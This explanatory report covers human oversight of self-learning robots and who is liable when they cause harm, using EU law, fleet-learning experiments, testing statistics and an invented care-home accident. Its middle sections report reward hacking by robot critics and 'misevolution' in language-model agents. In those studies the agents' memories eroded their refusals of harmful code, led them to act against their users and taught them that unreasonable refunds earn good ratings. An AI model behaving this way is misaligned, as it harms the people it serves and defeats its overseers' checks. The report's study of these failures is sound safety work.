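# Overseeing self-learning autonomous devices and finding who is responsible when they cause damage

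## What a self-learning device is and who may answer for it

A self-learning device is a physical machine that undergoes lasting changes in behaviour after its sale because of data from its own operation or that of similar machines. Robots, vehicles and drones can all be self-learning. Learning lets a machine adapt to a building, a road network or a group of people that its maker never saw, but a machine involved in an accident may no longer behave like the one its maker tested. This complicates human oversight, meaning people's ability to understand, approve, watch, correct and stop a device, and makes it harder to determine who is responsible for the damage.

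The question has become practical because AI-driven machines now work close to people. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) notes that such machines already deliver packages, patrol public spaces and help in elder-care homes. It lists unclear liability among the open risks and argues that current robot rules are poorly suited to highly autonomous, continuously learning machines, which are hard to test for safety with the usual methods.

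### Programmed, locked and self-learning machines

In traditional programming, an engineer writes a machine's rules by hand, such as "stop if the sensor detects an obstacle within half a metre". Anyone with the code can read the rule, and it stays the same until someone rewrites it. Machine learning replaces many such rules with parameters, which are numbers that a training process adjusts until the machine does well on examples. Parameters are much harder to read than rules, but they can be just as stable. In a locked system, they stay fixed until the maker issues a new version.

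In medical regulation, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used the word "locked" in a 2019 discussion paper to contrast locked algorithms with ones that continue to learn after distribution. An algorithm that keeps learning may respond to the same input with a different output than it gave when the FDA cleared it.

Most robots in use today are locked, meaning that they do not learn between updates. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers typically train a humanoid robot's control model in advance and then freeze it, even though the robot's surroundings and joints keep changing for years. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that all AI medical devices on the US market were also locked. Neither source surveys all robots, but a machine that changes its own behaviour at a customer's site is still the exception.

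Nguyen and colleagues distinguish a robot's immediate reactions from lasting changes by describing two loops. In the fast loop, which takes milliseconds to seconds, the robot senses and acts without changing its model, as when it swerves around a wheelchair. In the slow loop, which takes hours to months, accumulated experience alters the model, the memory or the way the robot plans, so it may later act differently in the same situation. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) similarly distinguishes online adaptation from continuous learning, in which robots gain skills gradually without full retraining.

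Nguyen and colleagues also require that the machine be able to start the change itself. That condition is too narrow for questions of responsibility, because a person injured by a changed robot suffers the same injury whether the robot or a server at the manufacturer started the update.

European law has not settled which devices count as self-learning. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets duties for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" but does not include the phrase in its lists of definitions.

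### One machine or a whole fleet

On-device learning changes one machine, so two robots of the same model, bought on the same day, come to behave differently. Fleet learning pools data from many machines to train one new version, which then goes to all of them. A fleet robot can still count as self-learning if it is locked between updates, because its behaviour changes with each version trained on the pooled data.

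Fleet learning has advanced quickly in 2026. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea, and used the results to improve one shared model. The model averaged a 95% success rate, and the procedure typically needed only a few hours of real-world running. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a similar process with up to 96 robots, in which people marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. The success rate on a phone-packaging task rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. These rates count finished tasks and don't directly measure how safely the robots move near people.

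In the 96-robot experiment, the two robots that the researchers used for testing had supplied none of the training data, so their behaviour changed entirely because of what other robots had done. Robots on the same task could also run different versions while learning went on, so an investigator could not tell from the model name on the casing which behaviour was active at a given moment.

A bad fleet update can reach every customer at once, but the maker holds the data and can test the new version before sending it. A bad on-device update stays in one building, but the maker may never see it, and the only trace of it may be inside the machine.

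### The people involved

Seven parties may influence what a self-learning device does or be harmed by it. One company can fill several of these roles, and the entries here describe the usual case.

| Party | What it can know | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The design, the original tests, any data that comes back from customers | The design, the limits on learning, later updates |
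| Supplier of the learned model | How it trained the model; often little about where the model will run | The model and its later versions |
| Integrator, who fits the device into a site or a larger system | How the robot, the model and the site's equipment work together | Settings, connections, added parts |
| Operator | The site, the people in it, complaints and near misses | Where, when and whether the device runs; staff training |
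| Supervisor | What the device is doing now, as far as the display shows it | Single actions: stop, correct, call for help |
| User who teaches the device | What the lesson was supposed to be | The examples and corrections that the device learns from |
| Bystander | What anyone nearby can see | Almost nothing, beyond stepping aside |

Nobody listed in the table knows both the learning method and the site well. The manufacturer and the operator would have to share what they know, but a contract might not require them to.

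The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the law on liability for defective products, defines "manufacturer" broadly. The term includes anyone who develops or produces a product, has someone else design or make it, or presents themselves as its maker by putting their name or trademark on it. A model supplier can also qualify. According to a recital (a passage of the law's preamble) in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, software developers, including providers of AI systems, should count as manufacturers.

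The operator is the person or organisation that puts the device to work and benefits from its use. In the Machinery Regulation, the word has a broader sense and covers anyone who installs, adjusts, cleans, repairs or moves a machine. The difference matters because a hospital that runs a robot and a technician who wipes its sensors are in very different positions when someone has to pay for damage. An "exposed person" in the regulation is anyone wholly or partly inside a danger zone, including a bystander.

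Teaching is the role people are most likely to take on without noticing. Wang and colleagues trained the shared model on human interventions as well as the robots' own attempts. In such a system, an employee who takes over the controls to get a stuck robot moving may also be supplying training data.

### When people can oversee the device

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as the deliberate activity of someone assigned to monitor a system and intervene. They measure its success by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. They expect several people to share the work: a person on the spot corrects individual outputs, developers look for trends over days or weeks and retrain the system, and compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties.

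These people can act before release, during operation or after an accident. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites a similar division into design time, run time and inspection time.

People can test each version of a locked system once, before release, and reject it. With on-device learning, there is new behaviour to test at every update, perhaps every night. Unless someone has built a check into the process, that behaviour takes effect before anybody has looked at it.

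During operation, responsibility falls on the supervisor. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) reserves the term "human overseer" for a person who is systematically prepared to monitor and intervene and is in a position to do so, which excludes anyone who only rubber-stamps decisions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* lists four requirements from earlier research: the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and fitting intentions. Of these, access to information is the one that learning weakens most. A supervisor may have a working stop button and intend to use it, yet not know that the robot has been passing people more closely since last night. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor oversight arrangements create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

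After an accident, oversight consists of inspection, which depends on what the machine recorded. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to react when a colleague steps out from behind some boxes. Without a record, neither the driver nor a safety representative can establish whether the fault lay with the sensors or the training data. If the forklift were self-learning, the cause would be even harder to establish, because the next update might overwrite the behaviour that led to the accident.

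### Blame, guilt and liability

"Responsible" can mean at least three things after an accident. Moral blame is the judgement that someone acted badly, and it doesn't require a court. Criminal guilt is a matter between the accused and the state, which prosecutes and punishes. Civil liability is a duty to compensate, and the dispute is typically between private parties, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law* (2003) explains. A tort is a legal wrong, such as carelessly injuring someone.

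Blame, criminal guilt and the duty to pay are separate questions that can have different answers. An employee who forgets to report a near miss may deserve some blame without having committed any crime, and her employer may end up paying. Lay people also seem to separate blame from payment. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites earlier research in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for machine-caused harm but expected developers to pay more. Courts need not follow these intuitions.

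In the University of Bern's *Who is responsible when an AI drone crashes?* (2026), the philosopher Vera Hoffmann-Kolss argues that a machine needs more than autonomy to be responsible for its actions. It would also have to be aware of their good and bad consequences and make independent decisions, and she does not believe that current autonomous systems meet those criteria. Her colleague Sebastiano Panichella, who develops safety tests for robots and drones, says responsibility may lie with users who misuse the machine or with a manufacturer whose design or technology is faulty.

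*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes the familiar way of assigning responsibility, which works well for ordinary machines. The operator answers for the damage a car causes when it functions as specified, and the manufacturer may answer when it does not, for instance because its brakes were badly installed. This pattern fits learning robots poorly, because a robot whose specification includes learning can function as specified and still act in a way that neither the operator nor the manufacturer chose. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem the "responsibility gap", and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) restates it for software agents.

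An injured person can sometimes be compensated even when no one is to blame, because some civil liability does not require fault. Fault liability requires proof that someone acted carelessly or intentionally, so a defendant who took proper care owes nothing, however bad the injury. Strict liability can apply even to a careful defendant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* explains that drivers have a duty not to injure anyone carelessly, while people blasting with dynamite have a duty not to injure anyone at all. Under strict liability, the injured person must still generally show what caused the damage, and a claim under EU product liability law also requires a defect in the product.

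### An invented accident

In February 2027 a manufacturer sells a delivery robot to a care home in Germany. The robot's control model comes from an outside supplier, and the robot learns from its own runs through the building. After an update one night in June, the robot keeps 0.3 m away from people instead of 0.5 m. Eight days later the robot knocks over a visitor, causing 60,000 euros of damage.

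The care home case is invented, but delivery robots have been involved in real accidents and lawsuits. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) describes a robot that entered a crossing against a red light in Tallinn that October. The bus driver braked sharply, standing passengers fell, and the robot drove away. Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, covers a lawsuit by a woman who alleges that a robot repeatedly struck and injured her. A locked robot could also cause injuries like these. In the care home case, the robot's behaviour also changed after it was sold.

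The date of the sale decides which rules apply. The new EU product liability rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. A robot that first reaches the market in February 2027 therefore falls under both. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is less help. Ståhl and Romani report that in May 2026 the EU took machinery out of the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules and gave the European Commission until August 2028 to move the AI-specific safeguards into machinery law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Act as a whole takes full effect only in 2028, after the robot starts work.

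It is unclear who should pay the 60,000 euros, because everyone who might be responsible can blame someone else. The care home chose to run the robot among residents and visitors and benefits from its work, but nobody there chose the 0.3 m distance. The manufacturer delivered a robot that kept half a metre away from people but could shorten that distance. The supplier built the control model, perhaps without ever having seen the building. The visitor had no say in any of this. Anyone supervising the robot had eight days to notice a difference of 20 centimetres, and that difference may not even have mattered, since a robot that kept its old distance might also have hit the visitor.

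## How a device changes after it is sold

A self-learning robot changes by repeatedly acting, recording what happened, scoring the result, proposing an update and storing it. In the invented accident, an update from this cycle took the care home's robot from 0.5 m to 0.3 m. Any of the five steps can introduce an unintended fault, which is easy to miss because the robot is often getting better at its main job at the same time.

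### One turn of the cycle

In 2026, Wang and colleagues trained a fleet of 16 robots that went through all five steps. Each robot ran a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a language instruction as input and outputs movements.

1. The robot acts. It carries out a short sequence of movements, takes new images and generates the next sequence. A person can take over if the run needs correcting.
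2. It records the run, including the images, the joint positions, the movements, any human corrections and the outcome.
3. The system scores the run. A run that ends in success earns 1, and everything else earns 0. Since a five-minute task yields only one such number, a separate network called a critic learns to estimate how promising each movement along the way was.
4. A central computer proposes an update. It draws a mixture of old and new records and shifts the model's parameters towards movements that the critic rates highly.
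5. The computer stores the new version and, after every 50 training steps, sends the latest one to all the robots.

The online training ran for four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of data. Evaluators graded each stage of the work on the four long tasks. The average grade was 0.68 for a model trained only on human demonstrations, 0.79 after training on stored data, and 0.91 after the online training, so learning during operation added 0.12. The robots also worked faster than they did with the demonstration-only model.

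An on-device learner can go through the same steps inside a single machine.

Scoring matters most for safety, because the cycle does not protect anything that the score leaves out. If the care home's robot earns 1 for every delivery that arrives on time, an on-time run that passes a visitor at 0.3 m scores the same as one that passes at 0.5 m. If the closer runs arrive on time more often, the updates will favour them, although nobody asked the robot to pass people more closely.

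Recording errors can be harder to notice. In the 96-robot experiment, a robot's control process sometimes crashed and restarted while a central server was still computing the robot's next movement. According to *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the system could then have recorded the server's late reply with the wrong images, without showing an error message, and the model would have learned from the mismatched pair. The researchers built the system to discard such replies.

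### The parts that can change

In their survey of robots that improve after deployment, Nguyen and colleagues describe a robot's state at any moment as s = (π, Φ, M, W, B), where the letters stand for policy, perception, memory, workflow and body. A change in any of the five could have produced the 0.3 m distance in the care home.

| Part of the state | What it holds | How it could shorten the distance |
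|---|---|---|
| Policy (π) | The learned rule that turns observations into movements | Training has favoured quicker paths past people |
| Perception (Φ) | The model that turns sensor data into an estimate of the surroundings | The robot overestimates how far away people are |
| Memory (M) | Stored skills, past runs and learned predictions | The robot reuses old runs in which passing closely caused no trouble |
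| Workflow (W) | The way the robot splits a job into steps and orders them | A new plan sends the robot down a narrow corridor at mealtimes |
| Body (B) | The software's description of the machine's own shape, sensors and motors | A faulty recalibration makes the robot narrower in software than it is in reality |

A visitor would see the same thing in all five cases, which is why an investigator needs records of what each update changed.

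The update rule is short:

sₙ₊₁ = E(sₙ, eₙ, θₙ)

Here n counts updates, and eₙ is the experience the robot has gathered. E is the procedure that computes the next state from the current state and that experience. The procedure's settings, θₙ, can also change, by a slower rule: θₙ₊₁ = F(θₙ, eₙ). The way a robot learns may therefore change after it is sold.

Between updates the state stays fixed. At each step t of the fast control loop, the robot observes xₜ and takes the action aₜ = πₙ(xₜ). The care home robot may have taken many thousands of actions under the June version before it hit the visitor.

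Nguyen and colleagues also write down what a robot should maximise over its whole life. V is the expected value of

Σₙ γⁿ [ Σₜ uₜ − p·D(sₙ, sₙ₊₁) − q·R(sₙ, sₙ₊₁) ]

on condition that every state stays within a set of safe states. The term uₜ is the usefulness of the robot's work at each step, and γ makes later periods count for less. D is the cost of changing faster than anyone can verify the changes, R is the cost of losing old abilities, and the weights p and q set how much each cost matters. With a high p and q the robot barely adapts. With a low p and q it adapts quickly but may lose what it could do before. The formula states an aim, and the experiments below mostly measured how often a robot finished its task.

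### Four routes to new behaviour

The survey sorts the ways a robot can change into four mechanisms, in order of increasing autonomy.

Self-learning means gaining new skills from a stream of experience while keeping the old ones. In the DayDreamer experiments, a four-legged A1 robot learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour, without a simulator or manual resets. The researchers then began pushing it, and within ten minutes it learned to withstand light pushes and get back up after hard ones. It could learn so quickly because it had a world model, a learned predictor of what each action will lead to, which let it train on many imagined steps for every real one.

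A robot self-adapts when it responds to a change it did not start, such as damage, a new floor or a new user. In work by Hu, Chen and Lipson, a legged robot with 12 driven joints used a single camera to learn a model of how its own body moves. The robot can compare the model's predictions with what the camera shows. A mismatch can reveal a damaged part, and the robot can then adjust its behaviour.

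Self-generation goes furthest because the robot or its training system creates the experience it learns from. In DreamGen, a video model adapts to a particular robot and then generates videos of that robot doing familiar and new tasks. Another model works out which movements would produce each video, and the robot's policy trains on the result. After this training, a humanoid performed 22 new behaviours, although the only human-controlled recordings showed one pick-and-place task in one environment. Another system, Eureka, automates the scoring by having a language model write the reward rules as code. In simulation, these rules outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of tasks. An engineer can read the code, but no human has specified the goal in it.

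The remaining mechanism, self-optimisation, improves existing behaviour. It most closely fits a delivery robot that can already do its job, and two recent systems show how it works.

In *Sentinel-VLA*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) describe a robot model that looks for tasks it can almost do. They run the model in many settings and pick those where it succeeds between 20% and 80% of the time, because tasks below that range are too hard to learn from and tasks above it leave little to learn. They then train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to the main model, on the successful runs from these settings. They blend the new adapter into the long-term one at a ratio of one to nine, so that no single round changes the robot much. A penalty during training pushes the new adapter to use different directions in parameter space from the old one, which should keep new skills from overwriting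 earlier ones.

On a real Piper arm, the complete system stacked cubes, poured water and swept up rubbish with an average success rate of 60%, against 46% for the established model π0, with 50 trials per task. Without continual learning, the same system reached 54%, a difference of six percentage points, or nine successes in 150 trials, which could be partly luck. Most of the advantage over π0 came from other parts of the design, such as a module that detects errors during a run. The 2.6 million recorded steps used to pre-train the model came from simulation.

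Bai, Gao and Shou (2025), in *EVOLVE-VLA*, deal with a problem that every robot faces after sale: nobody is there to mark each attempt as a success or a failure. They replace the human marker with a learned critic that compares two camera images and estimates how far the task has advanced between them. The system adds up these estimates as

vᵢ = vᵢ₋₁ + (100 − vᵢ₋₁) · cᵢ / 100

where v is the estimated percentage of the task completed and c is the critic's latest judgement, from −100 to 100. If v stands at 40 and the critic returns 50, the robot has covered half the remaining distance and v rises to 70. The running total smooths out some of the critic's errors, and its final value serves as the reward.

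All the results come from LIBERO, a simulated test with 40 tasks. Average success rose from 89.2% to 95.8%. In a harder trial, a model trained on one group of tasks had to practise another group with no demonstrations. Its success rate rose from 0% to 20.8%, so it still failed about four times out of five. Failures in a simulator do no physical damage, but Bai and colleagues warn that uncontrolled behaviour early in training could damage a real robot or its surroundings.

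### Learning on real robots

The strongest evidence that robots improve in use comes from 2025 and 2026. In *π∗0.6*, Physical Intelligence (2025) trained a vision-language-action (VLA) model on its own runs and on corrections from people who took over the controls. Robots running the trained model folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made drinks on a professional espresso machine.

The 96-robot experiment needed less human help. Its robots had already learned from demonstrations and corrections, and this stage added no new ones. When a run failed, the system took up to three seconds of images from shortly before the end and searched the whole fleet's successful runs for similar moments. Training then gave extra weight to what the successful robots had done at those moments. Average success over five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%, which *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports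 is 16.7 percentage points higher than when people steered the robots remotely. One robot's behaviour could therefore be corrected using the actions of a robot elsewhere that had succeeded in a similar situation.

Adding robots also speeds up learning. *SOP* (2026) compared fleets of one, two and four robots, each with at most 180 minutes to train. The time needed to reach 80% success fell almost in proportion to the number of robots. The comparison suggests that a larger fleet also adapts less narrowly to the quirks of any one workstation. A robot that learns alone in one care home lacks this protection. It may learn, for example, that a certain corridor is always empty at three o'clock, which will no longer be true if visiting hours change.

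These experiments leave little doubt that learning after sale works on physical machines, but neither the 96-robot experiment nor the one by Wang and colleagues included a count of near misses with bystanders.

### Losing a safety behaviour

Training a network on new material can change the parameters that held an old skill, weakening that skill. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. Li and colleagues saw signs of it on their real robot arm. When the model kept learning without the protective penalty, its average success rate fell from 54.0% to 44.7%, with drops on all three tasks. With 150 trials per version, the size of the drop is uncertain, but the robot probably did perform worse after the further learning.

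A robot can lose a rarely used safety behaviour without any change in its daily figures, although a general loss of skill would show up there. Nguyen and colleagues propose measuring forgetting as the average drop from best past performance to present performance across all the skills a robot has mastered. If a robot with 20 skills completely loses the ability to stop for a person lying on the floor, and the other 19 skills stay the same, its forgetting rate is only 5%. An average is therefore unsuitable for a skill that has to work every time. The survey separately proposes a protected set of safety measures that no update may worsen, but Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid system that enforces such a rule.

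The way a system selects its training data can make the problem worse. The 96-robot experiment kept only recent successful runs for training. If a care home's robot used the same method and met a fallen resident once a year, its stored runs would usually include no example. Li and colleagues' method skips any setting where the robot succeeds more than 80% of the time. A reliable emergency stop would therefore supply no new training data, and only the protective penalty would limit how much the next update could degrade it.

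Some methods reduce forgetting. LEGION, a robot arm that stores each kind of task as a separate component of its memory, had an average forgetting score of zero and an average success rate of 84% across ten tasks. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that a robot that never forgets would also be unsafe, because it would keep the calibration of a hand that a technician has since replaced. It is difficult to make a robot discard outdated information without also losing valid information that it rarely uses.

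Manufacturers that track only how fast their robots improve may also have a reason to choose a training method that preserves old abilities less well. On the LIBERO benchmark, plain retraining on one task after another carried over to new tasks better than methods designed for lifelong learning, but more of the robots' old abilities were lost.

### Earning the score without doing the job

Reward exploitation, or reward hacking, occurs when a system learns to score highly in a way its designers did not want. In one of Bai and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robot had to put a tin of soup and a tin of tomato sauce into a basket. The critic scored its progress at 97%, but the simulator judged the task a failure. A robot that keeps training on such scores gains little more reward for completing the task.

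The critic was generally inaccurate. On a test set of 100 successful and 100 failed runs, its best version had an F-score of 0.20, where 1 means perfect detection. Training on its estimates still improved the robot, so the method can help even when the critic is inaccurate, but better performance doesn't prove that the critic's estimates are sound. The simulator also made mistakes, such as accepting a book as correctly shelved because its coordinates were right, although the book was not properly inside the shelf.

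A care home would have no simulator to check the critic's scores. If the critic scores a tray as delivered while it is hanging over the edge of a table, only a person in the room can notice the mistake.

### Learning bad habits from good reviews

The most detailed evidence that self-improvement can make a system less safe comes from software. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents built on language models, with no robots involved. They define "misevolution" as self-improvement that takes an unintended direction and leads to harmful results. They looked for it in the model's parameters, the agent's memory, the tools it makes or downloads, and the workflow it follows.

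The memory experiments are the most relevant to a robot that stores its past runs. In one of them, a coding agent worked through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and wrote down the strategies that had helped. It refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code before this, but only 54.4% when it had access to its notes. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's parameters had not changed, so a manufacturer would not have prevented this by freezing the model and letting only the memory grow.

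Another experiment placed records of past cases in the memories of agents working in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. With these records, several leading models of 2025 acted against the interests of the user or the business more than 60% of the time, choosing actions that had earned good ratings before. One medical agent reassured a person with a gunshot wound and recommended deep breathing. Without the records, none of the models acted unsafely in these tests.

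Shao and colleagues also followed a customer-service agent through 100 rounds of simulated conversations. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, this was because it had received a high rating for an unreasonable refund a few rounds earlier and learned that refunds bring good ratings. When the model's parameters were changed through self-training, safety instead declined gradually over 200 training steps. Periodic testing can catch a gradual decline, but a sudden one can cause damage between tests, and the care home's robot had been running its new version for only eight days.

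The other two places, tools and workflows, gave similar results. When agents made their own tools and reused them in a second, more sensitive task, an average of 65.5% of trials were unsafe. An automatic search for a better coding workflow cut the refusal rate from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning workflow looked harmless, since it produced three answers and combined them. But the combining step tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was also the most harmful.

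Simple remedies only partly helped. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules brought its refusal rate back up to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

It is unclear how far these figures apply to robots, because refusing to write malicious code and keeping a distance from people are different abilities, and nobody has run the same experiment on a machine that moves among people. The same mechanism could still affect robots. A delivery robot that stores successful runs and looks them up later can draw the wrong lesson from one lucky shortcut, much as the service agent did from one refund.

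### A body that wears out

A robot's joints loosen, its motors weaken, its sensors drift and technicians replace its parts, so its description of its own body stops matching the machine. Nguyen and colleagues add this body drift as a fifth pathway to Shao and colleagues' four, and only physical systems have it.

Drift can cause an accident without any update. If the care home's robot has worn brakes but its software is still set for new ones, it will start braking too late. Drift can also lead a robot to learn the wrong thing. If a loose wheel causes errors, the robot may retrain its policy to compensate for a fault that disappears at the next service. And if engineers test a proposed update in a simulator, they test it on the body that the software describes, so the update may pass even though the real robot has changed.

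Even a temporary change to a robot's body, such as carrying a load, can greatly affect its performance. In one study, a humanoid had to lift and move 6 kg, more than it had carried in training. It completed the task in 93.3% of trials with a control system that estimated the load separately from other changes in its movement, and in 60% with one that estimated them together. Both systems got the load off the ground in nearly all trials, and the difference appeared only later in the task.

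### What else is different about a physical machine

A learning error in a robot can injure someone directly. Training or a user's preferences can change how much force a robot uses. In tests of GentleHumanoid, a control policy for a human-sized robot, the arm gave way when someone pushed it with about 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. Two conventional controllers gave way only at 24.6 and 51.1 newtons. The GentleHumanoid policy has an adjustable force limit. A limit of 5 newtons is gentle enough to hold a balloon, and 15 is strong enough to help a person stand up. A care robot that learned its limit from a sturdy resident could use too much force on a frail one and hurt them.

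Physical trials also can't be undone. A simulator can restart a failed attempt, but restoring last week's version of a robot's software only brings back its old behaviour and doesn't heal a person's broken hip. Learning by trial and error involves some errors, so choosing where they happen is a safety decision. One system, TTT-Parkour, has a humanoid robot scan unfamiliar ground, rebuild it in a simulator and practise there, all in under ten minutes. This moves most of the falls out of the real world, provided that the simulated ground is accurate.

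Robots often get no clear signal that something has gone wrong. A program that crashes leaves an error message, but a robot that brushes against someone's sleeve has to detect the contact with its own sensors, which may have drifted. An undetected failure is recorded as a success, and the next update uses that record.

Finally, robots of the same model differ in hardware and calibration from the start, and each then has different experiences in use. The 96-robot experiment used separate robots for testing because of those initial differences, but the test robots were of the same type as the others and did the same tabletop tasks. A factory test is less informative about a robot that has spent four months in one building, with its particular carpets, ramps and residents.

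van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, conclude that designers cannot fully foresee what an open-ended learning robot will learn, and that some harmful or unwanted behaviour will keep occurring whatever they do. Their argument is philosophical and concerns machines that set many of their own goals, which they admit are remote from most of today's applications. A delivery robot has a narrow purpose, and that limits the situations it will meet. But van Lier and colleagues hold that even a fixed purpose does not settle in advance what a robot will learn while pursuing it, and the care home's robot was still only delivering things when it learned to pass people at 0.3 m.

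## Deciding which changes to allow

If designers cannot foresee everything a robot will learn, someone has to decide which learned changes may take effect. Manufacturers and regulators can freeze the device and approve every new version, approve a range of changes in advance, or let the device learn within limits it cannot change. The care home's update from 0.5 m to 0.3 m would have had a different outcome under each approach.

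### Freezing, planning and limiting

With a frozen robot, everyone knows which version was running on a given day, and a tester can reject a bad one. But a known fault stays in the robot until its correction is approved, and the robot can't adapt to its own worn brakes in the meantime. Approval also depends on what the tester measures. Someone who checked only delivery times would have passed the 0.3 m version.

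Approving changes in advance suits devices that change often. The manufacturer describes what may change, how it will test each change and what result the device must reach, and the regulator reviews this plan once. A plan for the care home's robot might allow new routes and speeds but require at least half a metre between the robot and any person. The danger is that a change may have side effects the plan does not cover. If the plan permits "more efficient routes" but sets no minimum distance, the robot can end up closer to people without violating the plan.

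With fixed limits, nobody has to approve each update. A separate, locked piece of software monitors the robot's movements and stops it whenever a person comes within, say, half a metre. The limit applies whatever movement the learned software selects. But engineers can only write limits for dangers they have thought of, and the limits rely on sensors that may drift. A strict limit can also make the robot useless. A robot 0.6 m wide can't stay half a metre from a person 0.5 m wide as it passes them unless the corridor is at least 1.6 m across, so staff in an old building with narrower corridors would soon want the limit relaxed.

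A manufacturer can combine these approaches, for example by fixing the minimum distance, planning for changes in routes and requiring full approval for any change to perception. All three still depend on evidence that a changed robot is safe, and frequent updates make that evidence hard to collect.

### How much testing one version needs

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a version of its robot fails less than once in 10,000 hours. If failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The test must run long enough that a robot failing exactly once in 10,000 hours would have only a 5% chance of getting through without a failure:

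e^(−T/10,000) = 0.05, so T = 10,000 × ln 20 ≈ 29,957 hours

The test requires about 30,000 failure-free hours, or nearly three and a half years for one robot running day and night. Several identical robots can share those hours, but with weekly updates each version exists for only 168 hours, so the test requires 179 identical robots running without pause.

| Time between updates | Machines needed to show less than one failure in 10,000 hours | Machines needed to show less than one failure in 1,000,000 hours |
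|---|---|---|
| One year | 4 | 342 |
| 30 days | 42 | 4,161 |
| One week | 179 | 17,832 |
| One day | 1,249 | 124,823 |

The stricter target is reasonable. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each work eight hours a day runs for 2.92 million hours a year. At one failure per 10,000 hours, the fleet would fail 292 times a year, which is far too many if a failure means knocking someone over.

Even these figures assume no failures during the test. After one failure, the manufacturer needs about 47,400 hours in total to support the same claim. Good robots will often fail during the test. A robot that fails on average once in 20,000 hours, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 hours without a failure. It would have to be ten times as safe as the target to have about a three-in-four chance of passing.

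A short period of trouble-free use proves very little. If the care home's robot had run non-stop for eight days under the June version without incident, we could have concluded with 95% confidence only that it failed less than once every 64 hours or so on average.

Machines that learn on their own can't share the testing, because they are no longer identical. In a fleet of 179 robots that have each learned alone, one might have learned something dangerous and fail once every 100 hours on average, while the others never fail. The fleet would average one failure in 17,900 hours, well within the target, yet the people around that robot would face one or two failures a week. In nearly one week out of five, the robot would have no failures and the whole fleet would pass.

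The manufacturer could instead test the learning procedure by running it in many different buildings and examining the versions it produces. This would show how often the procedure produces a bad robot, but not whether a particular robot is bad.

Measuring a dangerous behaviour directly takes far less testing than waiting for accidents. If a robot's passing distance typically varies by about 10 cm from one run to the next, thirty runs past a test dummy give its average distance to within about 4 cm. An engineer could therefore have found in an afternoon that the distance had changed from 0.5 m to 0.3 m. The method only works for behaviours that someone has decided to measure, and it assumes that the robot treats a dummy like a person.

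In a UN debate on Russia's *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021), the Russian expert said it was impossible to verify the performance of AI systems. An expert from CLEPA, the association of European car-part suppliers, disagreed and pointed to statistical methods and to black-box testing, which judges a system only by its inputs and outputs. The calculation supports CLEPA for a large fleet that shares one version, but the Russian expert's view is closer to the truth for robots that learn individually and update every night, at least where the only evidence is a count of failures.

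### Five checks on an update

Engineers can rarely test every version fully, so they need ways to stop bad updates earlier. Nguyen and colleagues arrange the safeguards in five layers, starting with those that need the fewest resources, so that an update that changes too much never reaches the resource-intensive simulator. Parts of every layer except the rule that protects safety skills exist in working robots or software.

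Each update should change the robot so little that people can notice and reverse any harm. Li and colleagues limited updates on a real robot arm by blending one part of the new adapter with nine parts of the old. Related systems restrict how a robot trains or moves, but they do not limit the size of updates after sale. In one, engineers built a safety constraint into the training of a Unitree G1 humanoid, which then climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without a separate safety filter. In another, a readable, physics-based planner chose where a G1 should put its feet, and the robot crossed a beam 0.2 m wide twenty times without failing. Twenty crossings are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to 14% per crossing.

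Ten nightly updates of 2 cm would each look harmless, but together they would take the care home's robot from 0.5 m to 0.3 m. So the limit has to apply to both the latest step and the total change since a person last approved a version. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest tightening the limit when the robot's predictions are uncertain. After a technician replaces a gripper, for example, the robot would make only small corrections to its grasp until it had practised with the new part.

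**The system tests the proposed version in simulation**, using a physics simulator or a learned world model, before the real robot runs it. The tools for this are improving quickly. GaussGym can turn phone scans of a real site into a realistic simulation and run more than 100,000 steps a second. Genie Sim 3.0 generates over 100,000 test scenarios and grades the results automatically. A manufacturer could use such tools to run a new version through a simulated copy of the care home's corridors thousands of times in one night. However, neither platform directly tests whether a robot stays safe as it keeps changing, and the result depends on how accurately the robot, floor and people are simulated. For example, if the simulated residents always step aside, the test won't catch a robot that relies on them to do so.

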